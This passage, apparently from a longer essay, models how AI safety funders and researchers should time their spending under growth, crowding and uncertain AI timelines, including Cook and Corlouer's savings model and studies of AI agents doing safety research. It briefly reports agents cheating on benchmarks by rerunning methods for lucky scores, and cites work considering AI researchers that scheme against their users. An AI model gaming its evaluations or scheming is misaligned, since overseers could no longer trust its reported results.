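Accounting for these risks in the growth rate, as Forethought suggests, works well when losses are small and separate. If 100 trainees each have a 5% chance of leaving every year, about 38 remain after nineteen years, give or take five. A funder can lower the growth rate by about five percentage points, and the departures hardly affect how crowded the rest of the field is.

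The method fails when sudden losses affect much of the field at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a collapse in which the field loses 90% of its people and doesn't recover by the end of 2045. At k = 1, a unit of effort that survives is then worth ten times as much. The expected size of the field in 2045 is 44% of its size without a collapse, but the field will almost certainly be either much larger or much smaller than that. The table compares a calculation that uses the expected size with one that values each outcome separately and then averages. A value of 1 is what a unit is worth in 2045 if no collapse has happened.

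| What a collapse does to the unit | Value from expected sizes | Average over outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroys it completely | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Shrinks it by 90%, like the field | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaves it intact | 2.3 | 6.6 |

Using expected sizes makes the fragile unit look more than twice as valuable as it is, and the robust unit look about a third as valuable as it is. It gives the correct value for a unit that shrinks in step with the field, because the unit's loss is offset by the benefit of a less crowded field. A funder choosing between a training programme that depends on the field's largest donor and a reserve held outside AI shares would therefore need to consider how much of each would survive a collapse, as well as how fast each is likely to grow.

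The figure of 6.6 for the robust unit is probably too high. It depends on a surviving unit becoming ten times as useful after a collapse. That may be true if a donor went bankrupt, but it is much less likely if the field collapsed because people in power had stopped believing its warnings. If a surviving unit became only twice as useful, its average value would be 1.6.

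## Allowing for later arrivals and for work that can wait

Even if the field never collapses, everyone who joins later makes early work a smaller part of the total. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that if the AI safety community kept growing at its current pace, a world with 20 years until transformative AI might see almost 1,000 times as much total effort as a world with five. Judged only by how neglected it is, work for the five-year world would then be 1,000 times as important.

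### How much later arrivals dilute early work

We can check the figure by dividing the 20 years into four five-year blocks. If effort grows by a factor of x from one block to the next, the 20-year world gets 1 + x + x² + x³ times as much effort as the five-year world. That sum reaches 1,000 when x is about 9.6, which means effort grows 57% a year.

| Yearly growth of the field | Total effort in the 20-year world relative to the five-year world |
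| --- | --- |
| 17% | 19 |
| 25% | 42 |
| 40% | 191 |
| 57% | 970 |

The rates of 17% and 40% are the low and high estimates of recent growth from headcounts, so the commenter's figure is probably several times too high. Even 42, the ratio at 25% growth, is a little high because it leaves out work done before today. Counting that work lowers the ratio to 28 if the field has long grown at that rate.

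How much the dilution matters depends on whether the early effort leads to more work later. With 25% field growth and a crowding exponent, k, of 1, a finished paper that leads to nothing else has 1/42 as much leverage in the 20-year world as in the 5-year world. The fraction rises to about a tenth for a researcher who produces the same amount every year, because she has four times as long to work. It rises to 0.36 if her output, including that of people she trains, grows by 15% a year, though someone has to pay for the extra years.

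The commenter's overall guess, a penalty of about tenfold per decade, was much milder than the headline number. It combined a twentyfold loss from crowding with a doubling of tractability. To cancel a tenfold penalty, the results of a grant would have to grow by 26% a year. Another reader guessed a three- to fivefold penalty, which would take only 12 to 17%. The commenter accepted that very effective field-building could probably overcome the penalty in some cases. A line of trainees that grows by 14% a year, as in the earlier example with a three-year delay, becomes 3.7 times as large in a decade. That would cancel a penalty near the low end of the other reader's range, but offset well under half of the commenter's.

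Direct work that doesn't grow could still be worth more in the 20-year world if five years of effort were almost certain to fail. Suppose the logarithm of the effort needed follows a bell curve, and the 20-year world gets 42 times as much effort. Whatever the width of the curve, an extra unit of direct work does more good in the 20-year world only if the five-year world's total effort had less than about a 0.3% chance of being enough. Very few people working on short timelines can think their chances are that low.

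Some people find it reassuring that work on making AI more capable seems to be growing faster than work on making it safe, since safety would then stay neglected. One reader of McAleese's count estimated from rough evidence that capabilities staff grow by 30 to 40% a year. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, but not all of those employees do research. The reader also noted that the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years, or 41% a year. If capabilities staff grow by 35% a year and technical safety staff by McAleese's 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff will fall by 63% in nine years.

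This doesn't help early safety work keep its leverage. If the outcome depends on the amount of safety research, capabilities researchers affect it mainly by changing when transformative AI arrives, and each scenario already fixes that date. If the outcome depends on safety's share of all AI research, one more safety researcher has less effect as the capabilities workforce grows, and her line of trainees would have to grow by 30 to 40% a year to keep its leverage.

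More recent figures measure computing power instead of staff. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classed work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. But a single week at one company can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

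### When long-timeline work can wait

Another objection is that early work may keep its value but nobody has to do it yet. The 2023 list of considerations gives an example in which only 500 people will ever work on AI safety, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If they split their effort evenly between the two dates until 2033, and that year passes without transformative AI, all 500 will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043. The 2033 problem will then have received 2,500 person-years and the 2043 problem 7,500. To give each problem 5,000, everyone has to work on the earlier date first.

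If returns are logarithmic, the best policy is to give equally likely arrival dates equal effort. With a 30% chance of arrival in 2033, the same reasoning would assign 60% of a constant workforce to the earlier date during the first decade. If the workforce instead grew by 25% a year, only a tenth of all the work over the two decades would happen before 2033. Even if everyone worked on the earlier date until then, it would get far less than the half it should get if the two dates were equally likely.

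The example assumes that a year of preparation for 2043 is worth the same before 2033 as after it. Suppose instead that one person-year of this preparation before 2033 is worth m person-years after it. If p is the probability of arrival in 2033, the best share of people to assign to preparing for that date during the first decade is p × (1 + m) / m, up to 100%.

| Value of an early start (m) | Share on 2033 if its chance is 50% | Share on 2033 if its chance is 30% |
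| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | 55% | 33% |
| 100 | 51% | 30% |

The objection is right about work with an m of 1 or less, and weaker for work that gains from an early start. But even when an early start is worth a hundred times as much, about half of the people should still prepare for 2033 if the two dates are equally likely. Because returns are logarithmic, the first people to prepare for either date are very valuable, so a large growth multiplier can't justify having no one prepare for the earlier one.

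### A test for work that can't wait

Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour helps estimate m. He thought specific research done decades early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong problem, duplicate what other people would have done anyway, or take more effort than it would with later tools.

Apart from growth, Ord gave three reasons to start early. Changing course early saves more effort, for example if a community is training specialists when it needs generalists. Lasting improvements, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth. Ord was least sure about the last reason. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at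 most, which would rarely justify starting research nine or nineteen years ahead.

A funder can test a long-timeline project by imagining that it starts at the end of 2035 instead of now, with the same people or with the same money plus its returns, and asking what would be missing at the end of 2045. A detailed plan to secure a particular kind of AI system would probably lack nothing, and the later plan would fit the actual systems better. A politician who started in local government nine years later would probably hold a more junior post. A record of AI incidents would lack nine years of data that nobody could collect afterwards.

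For money, the test must also include the return on savings. Under the earlier assumptions, savings grow by 5.3% a year after allowing for rising pay, so a dollar saved for nine years buys 1.6 times as much research. If the dollar instead pays for training whose benefits grow by 14% a year, those benefits are 3.3 times as large after nine years. Starting early is then worth about twice as much as waiting, which justifies moving some money away from the earlier date, but not most of it.

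The length of the wait also matters. A project that grows by 15% a year loses 13% of its eventual size if it starts a year late, and 72% if it starts nine years late. Someone worried about transformative AI arriving by the end of 2027 could therefore spend a year on that scenario and lose little if it arrives much later. But when 2028 begins, there will probably still be a real chance of arrival within a year, so there will be the same reason to delay again. A funder who delays each year for this reason until the end of 2035 loses 72%.

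Early research can pass the test if it does more than answer a technical question. Ord's examples were research that shows whether a risk is credible, attracts mainstream academics or gives a young movement something concrete to support. Cotton-Barratt also concluded that work on late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should design it to do so. If nobody reads a technical paper about AI in 2045 until 2040, it probably could have been written later.

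Cotton-Barratt also mentions that waiting is risky, because there may be no later period in which to do the work, or an unforeseen event may ruin the preparations. This risk makes any work whose benefits come late less valuable, even if the work started early. It doesn't favour long-timeline projects over short-timeline ones.

### What AI systems can already do in safety research

The 500-person example also assumes people will do the work. If AI systems do most safety research by the critical period, a larger human field may matter much less. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

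The figure comes from a prototype index that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. It covers all AI research without separating out safety, and Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Still, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. If 12% of them worked on safety, matching the share of computing power, that would be 3,600 agents at one company, more than three times the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field. An agent isn't equivalent to a full-time researcher, but the comparison shows how quickly AI labour could crowd the field.

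The results on safety research itself depend heavily on the task. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents beat human researchers at one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then tested agents on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on small models and comparing scores on public benchmarks.

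The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%.

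Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from each result and try again, and their score was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. There were also signs of side effects, as scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, though each drop was within the margin of error.

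The agents' cost advantage is smaller than the hourly rates suggest. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. But five agents working for 48 hours each cost $960 in total, and a researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. The agents also needed about 75 hours on an expensive chip to train the models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them two and one out of six.

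The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their budget unspent.

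Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found nearly all the same failures.

Since both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. Chen's agents learned from a benchmark whether each attempt had worked, but Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea deserved more time. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Even on measurable tasks, they confirmed that agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

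AI's weakness in research judgement may not last. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, so their verdicts might help train better AI researchers. But because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. Newer models have also come out since these experiments. A plan for 2035 or 2045 that relies on AI still lacking research judgement is therefore risky.

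### How AI labour changes the comparison between timelines

If AI researchers can replace human ones, each extra person is worth less in every scenario. The effect on compounding depends on whether AI adds more labour on long timelines than on short ones. The next table assumes a human field of 1,000 people at the end of 2027 that grows by 25% a year, a grant whose results grow by 15% a year, and k = 1. The amounts of AI labour are invented and given as the equivalent number of human researchers.

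| AI labour in the 2027 scenario | AI labour in the 2045 scenario | Grant's leverage in 2045 relative to 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 8.0 |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 5.6 million | 0.22 |

Leverage reaches 8.0 because AI labour cuts the value of an extra person in 2027 to about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, but cuts it only to about a third in 2045, when the human field is much larger. The grant does less good in both scenarios than it would without AI researchers, even though the leverage looks excellent for compounding.

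The 2045 scenario probably has more AI labour, because computing power is likely to be more plentiful. Forethought also expects slower progress beyond human level on long timelines, which would give AI researchers more time to work before the most important decisions. The grant has equal leverage in the two scenarios if 2045 has about twelve times as much AI labour as 2027, but nobody can estimate the actual ratio well.

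The comparison changes if AI can run experiments but people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. Suppose those two tasks take a fifth of the time on a project, and AI makes everything else almost instant. Projects then go about five times as fast, and making AI even faster would hardly help. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar limit at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

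Each person with good judgement would produce five times as much, but so would everyone else. At k = 1 the two effects cancel, so an extra person is worth the same as before, while at k = 0.5 an extra person is worth about 2.2 times as much. Training more people for this work would still be useful, but it would face the same crowding from later arrivals.

### Which early investments lose value and which gain

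Training people only to write code and run routine experiments is the investment most likely to lose value. Projects that are mostly engineering are also good ones to postpone, because the same money may soon buy much more engineering. Such a project can still make sense now if it gives a researcher a reputation that later gets her access to better systems or a job supervising them.

Money gains because it can buy whichever kind of labour turns out to be useful. At $4 an hour instead of $150, a dollar buys almost 38 times as many hours. But other donors and companies get the lower price too. At k = 1, a saved dollar is worth no more than before, because its share of all the labour bought for safety hasn't changed. At k = 0.5, its value rises about sixfold if AI labour can do the work the donor needs.

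The donor also has to be able to buy that labour. In the comments on the forum post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, one person expected several companies to keep selling access to models close to the best available. Others replied that the companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or sell their best models only to large, trusted customers. In that case, a donor may need an agreement with an AI company as well as savings.

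The post argues that even an unfinished research agenda can be valuable, because AI systems could continue it. People would need to make only enough progress to explain the problem and show why it matters. The argument applies particularly to theoretical work that might take people decades to finish. Unlike most arguments for such work, it holds even if transformative AI arrives soon, so it's a reason to care less about timelines when choosing theoretical research, not to favour long ones.

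A sceptical commenter thought short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful. The time could go to more urgent problems, and a mistaken agenda might mislead the AI researchers. Someone also has to persuade whoever controls the AI researchers to pursue the agenda, so its author's credibility may matter as much as its content.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are mixed evidence for handing research over to AI. Thirty groups of agents that were given a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. But in a test on flattery, agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score when they began by reviewing published research, and only 21% when that step was removed. This is weak evidence because each condition had only one run, but it suggests that published research may help agents more than a single proposal does, at least when they can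 measure their success on a benchmark.

Good benchmarks and ways of checking research may therefore gain the most. Chen's agents could make progress only because people had already turned vague worries such as deception into something measurable. New or rare failures often have no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AIs working as researchers could do a huge amount of work on better ways to evaluate AI output. But it also considers that they might be scheming against the people who rely on them, in which case people would need a way to check the work without trusting the AI.

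Even these investments need upkeep. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks have to change as models improve, because a test that a strong model passes easily can't guide further work. A benchmark built in 2026 may be very useful by the end of 2027 and nearly worthless by 2045. But the people who built it may still know how to turn a new, vague worry into a test, and they can teach others.

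## A model of when to save, build and spend

A funder deciding whether to start a project now or save the money has to weigh the growth of her savings against the chance that AI arrives before she has spent them. In 2022 Cook and Corlouer modelled this decision for a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year she divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings, aiming to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well.

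### From money to a chance of success

Three equations describe how the funder's money (M), the stock of research (R) and the stock of influence (I) change each year. A prime marks the yearly change.

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^η × R^s − λR

I′ = c × y^θ × I^u − μI

Research here includes skilled researchers and safe models as well as findings, and influence ranges from personal contacts to legislation. The two stocks combine into preparedness, P:

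P = [γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If AGI arrives in year t, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(P − P₀)))

The funder chooses her spending to maximise

U = ∫ f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−δt) dt

U is the sum, over all future years, of the probability that AGI arrives that year times the chance of success, with later successes counting for less.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main input |
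| --- | --- | --- |
| M | Money, in millions of dollars | 4,000 in 2022 |
| r | Yearly growth of unspent money | 20%, falling to 8.5% |
| x, y | Yearly spending on research and on influence | The funder's choice |
| η, θ | Spending exponents for research and influence | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| s, u | Spillover exponents for research and influence | 0 and 0.3 |
| λ, μ | Yearly decay of research and influence | 3% and 25% |
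| c | Influence a given sum buys, relative to 2015 | 0.6 in 2022, falling to 0.02 |
| γ | Weight on research in preparedness | 0.6 |
| ρ | How well research and influence replace each other | 0.3 |
| b | Steepness of the S-shaped curve | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| P₀ | Preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success | Depends on difficulty |
| f(t) | Probability density of AGI arriving in year t | Log-normal curve |
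| δ | Yearly discount on later success | 2% |

One published copy of the model omits the reciprocal in Q, which would produce probabilities above 1. It also subtracts a negative decay rate for influence, which would make influence grow. The equations above correct both errors.

The spending exponents describe how inefficient it is to spend quickly. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much influence. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for developers' attention, eventually costing 50 times as much as in 2015, or 30 times as much as in 2022.

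At ρ = 1, research and influence would be fully interchangeable, but at 0.3, a shortage of either holds preparedness back. For example, with 100 units of research and 10 of influence, ten more units of influence raise preparedness by about 10, while ten more of research raise it by only 3.5.

If the growth rate of money falls smoothly at the speed Cook and Corlouer assume, an unspent dollar grows to about $3.50 after nine years and $8.80 after nineteen. The 2% annual discount rate accounts for other catastrophes that could make the work useless, and it makes a success in 2100 worth 21% as much as one in 2022.

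In the model, difficulty is defined by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately and by how steeply that chance rises with preparedness. In the easy case, the chance starts at 25% and takes about 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach 50%. In the medium case it starts at 10% and takes 22 more units, and in the hard case it starts at 4% and takes 64.

### Why time helps even if nothing grows

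A reduced version of the model can be worked by hand. Suppose only research matters, nothing decays, and money earns no interest. A funder who spends $100m evenly over T years spends 100/T million a year, so she gets

T × (100/T)^0.3 = 100^0.3 × T^0.7

units of research. That is about 4.0 units if she has one year, 18.5 if she has nine and 31.3 if she has nineteen. Nothing has compounded. The first million dollars spent in a year buys a whole unit of research, but the hundredth adds only about 0.012 units, so it pays to spread the money out.

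Adding interest changes less than one might expect:

| Years available | No interest | 8.5% interest, even spending | 8.5% interest, best schedule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 18.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| 19 | 31.3 | 38.6 | 40.4 |

Under the best schedule, spending rises by about 12% a year, and the funder with nineteen years gets ten times as much research as the funder with one. Most of the difference comes from spending more slowly, which alone accounts for a factor of almost eight. Compounding growth adds less than 30% on top.

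The benefit of spreading money out also applies mainly to the field as a whole, because returns in the model depend on everyone's combined spending each year. If the field spends $300m every year, a donor with $1m buys almost the same amount of research whether she gives it all at once or over nineteen years. If the field's budget is rising, she buys more by giving early.

More research doesn't necessarily mean higher leverage. If returns to research were logarithmic (k = 1), having more time wouldn't raise leverage, because 1% more money buys 0.3% more research over any period. The result is different with the S-shaped curve. The next table shows what an extra $1m would be worth in the $100m example, without interest, at each of the three difficulty settings.

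| Difficulty | Chance of success with 1, 9 and 19 years | Value of an extra $1m, relative to 1 year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 42%, 93%, 99% | 1, 1.2, 0.2 |
| Medium | 14%, 41%, 72% | 1, 9, 13 |
| Hard | 5%, 10%, 17% | 1, 9, 24 |

If the problem is easy, nineteen years of ordinary work nearly solve it, so an extra million adds little. If it is hard, the field is still on the lower part of the curve after nineteen years. Each unit of preparedness there makes the next one more valuable, so k in the earlier calculation is negative. Someone who thinks AI safety is very hard therefore has a reason, independent of growth, to value long timelines.

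But the example fixes the budget at $100m. If many governments and new donors start funding the work, even a hard problem could be on the flat top of the curve by 2045, and the extra million would then be worth very little.

### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer used a computer to search for the best schedule in the full model. The search can miss the best answer, so the results are the best schedules they found. The table shows the share of her money the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. Each median represents a range of possible AGI arrival dates. For instance, in the 2030 column, the chance of AGI by 2027 is 25%.

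| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row shows ranges because the figures differ slightly between parts of their post. In every case, spending splits about evenly between research and influence.

At 35% a year, the funder would have about a fifth of her money left after eight years, even with growth. At 5%, her money would roughly double. So under this model, growth is a good reason to save if AGI is probably decades away, but not if it is probably close.

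If the median date for transformative AI is 2030, a harder problem makes faster spending better because there's no time to save, but with a 2050 median it makes slower spending better because savings can later carry the field to the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer found the same pattern when they varied the budget. A funder with a tenth of the money saves more, and one with ten times as much spends at a far higher rate.

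The spending schedule matters more if AGI is near. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raises U by 12 to 39% if the median AGI date is 2030, and by 2 to 12% if it is 2050. These are relative gains, so a 39% improvement would turn a 20% chance of success into about 28%.

The model's results for different budgets imply a rough value for the crowding exponent, k. With a tenth of the assumed $4 billion, the funder achieves 29% as much as with the full amount. With half, she achieves 69%, and with ten times as much, 211%. Comparing the gain per extra dollar across these budgets gives a k of about 0.4 to 0.6 up to roughly $4 billion, and about 1.2 beyond it. That would make compounding much more promising in a poorly funded field than in a rich one. But these values of k follow from the curve and exponents used in the model, so they aren't independent evidence.

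In November 2022 Cook added a simulation that let nearly all the inputs vary at once. The best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change her rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. The simulation used few samples, but it suggests that accounting for uncertainty about the inputs makes the best spending rate lower than in many of the individual cases. Even so, the best rates were higher than the community's actual rate, which Cook and Corlouer thought was at most 3%.

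### Betting against one's own forecast

Some people expect AGI soon but think they can do nothing useful by then, so they prepare for the less likely case in which it comes late. Cook and Corlouer found that this is rarely the best plan. It takes a combination of conditions:

- the chance of success is very low now but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation that is achievable within a few decades;
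- the discount rate is low;
- influence either doesn't become much more expensive or doesn't matter much.

In their example, the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, but the chance of success if it arrived immediately is 0.1%. The discount rate is 0.5%, and research can largely replace influence (ρ = 0.8). At a 0.1% chance of success, an extra unit of preparedness does about 1/250 as much good as it would at 50%. Money spent preparing for an early arrival is therefore nearly wasted, while money saved could, if AGI is late, help the funder reach a level of preparedness where each extra unit does much more good.

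A low chance of early success is a reason to delay spending only if the field can reach the steep part of the curve later. If the field would stay on the flat lower part this century whatever the funder did, a steadier rate of spending is better.

The opposite bet is to spend quickly despite expecting AGI to come late. This makes sense with a very high discount rate. It can also make sense when research can't replace influence, and influence either fades quickly or is about to become much more expensive. The example of this second case has a median AGI date of 2050, medium difficulty and a ρ of about zero. If AI developers will listen to safety advocates this year but governments and large companies will crowd the advocates out within a decade, influence is cheap only now. A funder might then spend heavily in 2026 without believing that AGI is near.

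Cook and Corlouer thought the second bet deserved more study because the opportunity to make it disappears. But on their figures, access fades so quickly that the funder would have to keep paying to maintain it, or use it soon to obtain something more durable, such as a law.

### Building capacity before using it

The second model is closer to the choice that a person or an organisation faces. Capacity, K, includes skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge as well as money. The funder can let it grow or use part of it, z, on direct work that helps immediately but soon loses its value:

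K′ = rK − z

W′ = c × z^0.3 − 0.5W

W is the stock of useful direct work, such as applying safety methods to current AI systems or asking developers for favours. The chance of success is again an S-shaped function of W. Direct work decays continuously at a rate of 50% a year, which leaves 61% of it useful after one year and 37% after two. (Cook and Corlouer give 37% as the one-year figure.) Its cost rises too, but at most to twice its 2015 level, because much of this work doesn't compete with other groups.

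Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing later to 20%. At first, the funder should use up to about 3% of her capacity a year on direct work if the median arrival year is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10% if it is 2030. In all cases, use is heaviest after the most likely arrival year, because for a while after that year capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls.

These results depend on very strong growth. If nobody used any capacity, it would be 14 times as large after nine years and about 120 times as large after nineteen. That is roughly the increase that looked implausible for headcounts earlier. Capacity is broader than headcount, and the model lets growth slow, but never below 20% a year, however large the field becomes. A ceiling on growth would favour using more capacity earlier.

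The initial rate of use also depends on the shape of the timeline. The log-normal curve starts at zero, so it gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that giving those years more probability would raise the initial rate.

The model also separates building capacity from using it more sharply than most projects do. Forethought points out that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can move to other problems if AI comes later. A junior researcher who spends 2027 testing safeguards on current models uses up a year but may end it a far better researcher, so a project like hers only partly requires choosing between z and K.

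In December 2022 Cook extended both models to estimate the value of better timeline forecasts. He compared a short forecast, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast, then switched to the short one and changed her spending to match, raised U by about 40%. Switching the other way raised it by about 20%. If success was hard, funders who had been wrongly confident in short timelines gained the most, presumably because they would otherwise have spent money that could have grown.

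A funder gained almost nothing by changing her plan when her confidence in the short forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, and she gained little even when it moved from 40% to 60%. Someone who already takes both forecasts seriously probably shouldn't spend much more time refining her timelines before choosing how fast to spend her money.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest gap is that it leaves out other funders. Cook and Corlouer assume that one funder controls the whole budget, so her resources always grow at the same rate as the field's (g = G). The model can therefore show how quickly the whole community should spend as timelines lengthen, but not whether one grant's growth outpaces crowding.

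They include rivals only through the rising price of influence. They leave out research by universities, governments and AI companies, and call this probably the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. The omission hardly matters if outsiders do little research, but if outsiders do a great deal, they will largely determine the outcome and the funder's schedule will make little difference.

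They suggest approximating outside research by raising the discount rate to reflect the chance each year that someone else solves the problem. This would favour faster spending. But outside researchers could also make later grants more productive, by training staff or building tools that grantees could use, and a higher discount rate can't account for that.

The model also assumes that nothing the funder does changes when AGI arrives. A campaign that delayed AGI by two years would therefore get no credit for the delay, even though extra years are very valuable on the reduced example's figures. Cook and Corlouer expected this assumption to have little effect on the results if timelines are short, but were less sure about long timelines.

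The model has around 40 inputs. Cook guessed many of them in minutes, and changing several together can reverse the advice. The post also isn't always consistent about the benefits. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, its table shows a 15% gain over spending 4% a year, but the figure in the discussion is around 30%.

The model's optional "fire alarm" feature has a known fault. The alarm is a warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder can spend part of her remaining money. Cook and Corlouer meant to make this late spending less productive by giving it smaller exponents, such as 0.05 for research. But a smaller exponent lowers output only when the number being raised is above 1. If spending of $500m is measured in millions, an exponent of 0.05 gives 1.4 units and an exponent of 0.3 gives 6.5. If it is measured in billions, they give 0.97 and 0.81, so the smaller exponent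 makes late spending look more productive. Cook later acknowledged the problem in forum comments and said he had not recalculated the results. The main results are unaffected because they assume no alarm.

Several of the model's inputs are out of date. If 15% of the community's money was for AI safety, as Cook and Corlouer assumed, the AI safety budget without Bankman-Fried's fortune would have been about $2.3 billion instead of $4 billion or more. In the model, a funder with half the assumed budget achieves 69% as much. Grantmaking has also grown since 2022, so the finding that the community spends too slowly may no longer hold. Cook and Corlouer also expected AI's contribution to safety research to make little difference overall, which was a more reasonable view in 2022 than it is now.

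### Two other approaches to saving

An earlier, simpler model by Michael Dickens gave much lower spending rates. In his model, AGI is safe if total research spending reaches some unknown threshold before AGI arrives. Donors decide once per decade how much to spend and invest the rest. If humanity survives, any money left over still does good, and each doubling of it adds the same amount of good.

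With a median AGI arrival date around 2050, spending in Dickens's model peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, spending is 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that. If it is 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for the first fifty years. An earlier draft gave no value to money left over after AGI and produced much higher spending rates, so the results depend heavily on that assumption. Cook thinks money most likely won't be useful after AGI, and therefore leans toward giving faster.

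When a commenter asked about people instead of money, Dickens tried a version in which community building returns 20% a year and the field starts with 1% of the labour it needs. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best plan was to do only community building until then. He wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly. The plan would leave nobody doing direct research if AGI arrived in 2035, which shows that a high constant growth rate can lead such models to extreme plans.

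Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies the timing of philanthropy in general. A single funder with a constant return on her savings should spend the same fraction of them every year. Written with a spending exponent η, the fraction is

(i − ηr) / (1 − η)

where r is the return on savings and i is her impatience, the yearly rate at which she discounts later benefits. If i is smaller than ηr, there is no best plan, because waiting another year always looks better.

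Cook and Corlouer's long-run inputs fall in that range. Their exponent of 0.3 and return of 8.5% give an ηr of 2.55%, which is above their discount rate of 2%. A funder with those inputs would save forever if AGI never came, but the possibility of AGI gives her a reason to stop. If research done after AGI arrives is worthless and returns to the research stock are constant, a steady yearly chance of arrival adds to i. The spending rate is then about 12% if the median arrival date is eight years away, as 2030 was in 2022, and about 3% if it is 28 years away.

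These rates are well below most of Cook and Corlouer's, probably partly because the funder in their model also has to buy influence before its price rises. Under the formula, with the eight-year median, raising the return on savings from 8.5% to 12% lowers the best spending rate by only 1.5 percentage points.

Trammell's main result concerns two funders of the same cause who differ in patience. In the simplest case, the less patient funder pays for everything at first, and the more patient one spends nothing until the other has run out of money. If impatient funders hold most of a cause's money, a rule forcing a small, patient funder to spend a minimum each year is nearly as bad for her as losing all her money.

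This implies that a small AI safety donor should check how fast larger funders are spending before she copies the best schedule for the whole field. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* similarly defines patience as thinking that the community currently spends too fast. A donor who believes the field should spend 12% should give quickly if everyone else spends 3%, and save if they spend 25%.

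None of this shows how the price of reducing risk will change. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding settles this for existential risks. Savings can grow for twenty years and still buy less safety than the original sum would have if the cheapest opportunities disappear.

### Newer models and the current dispute

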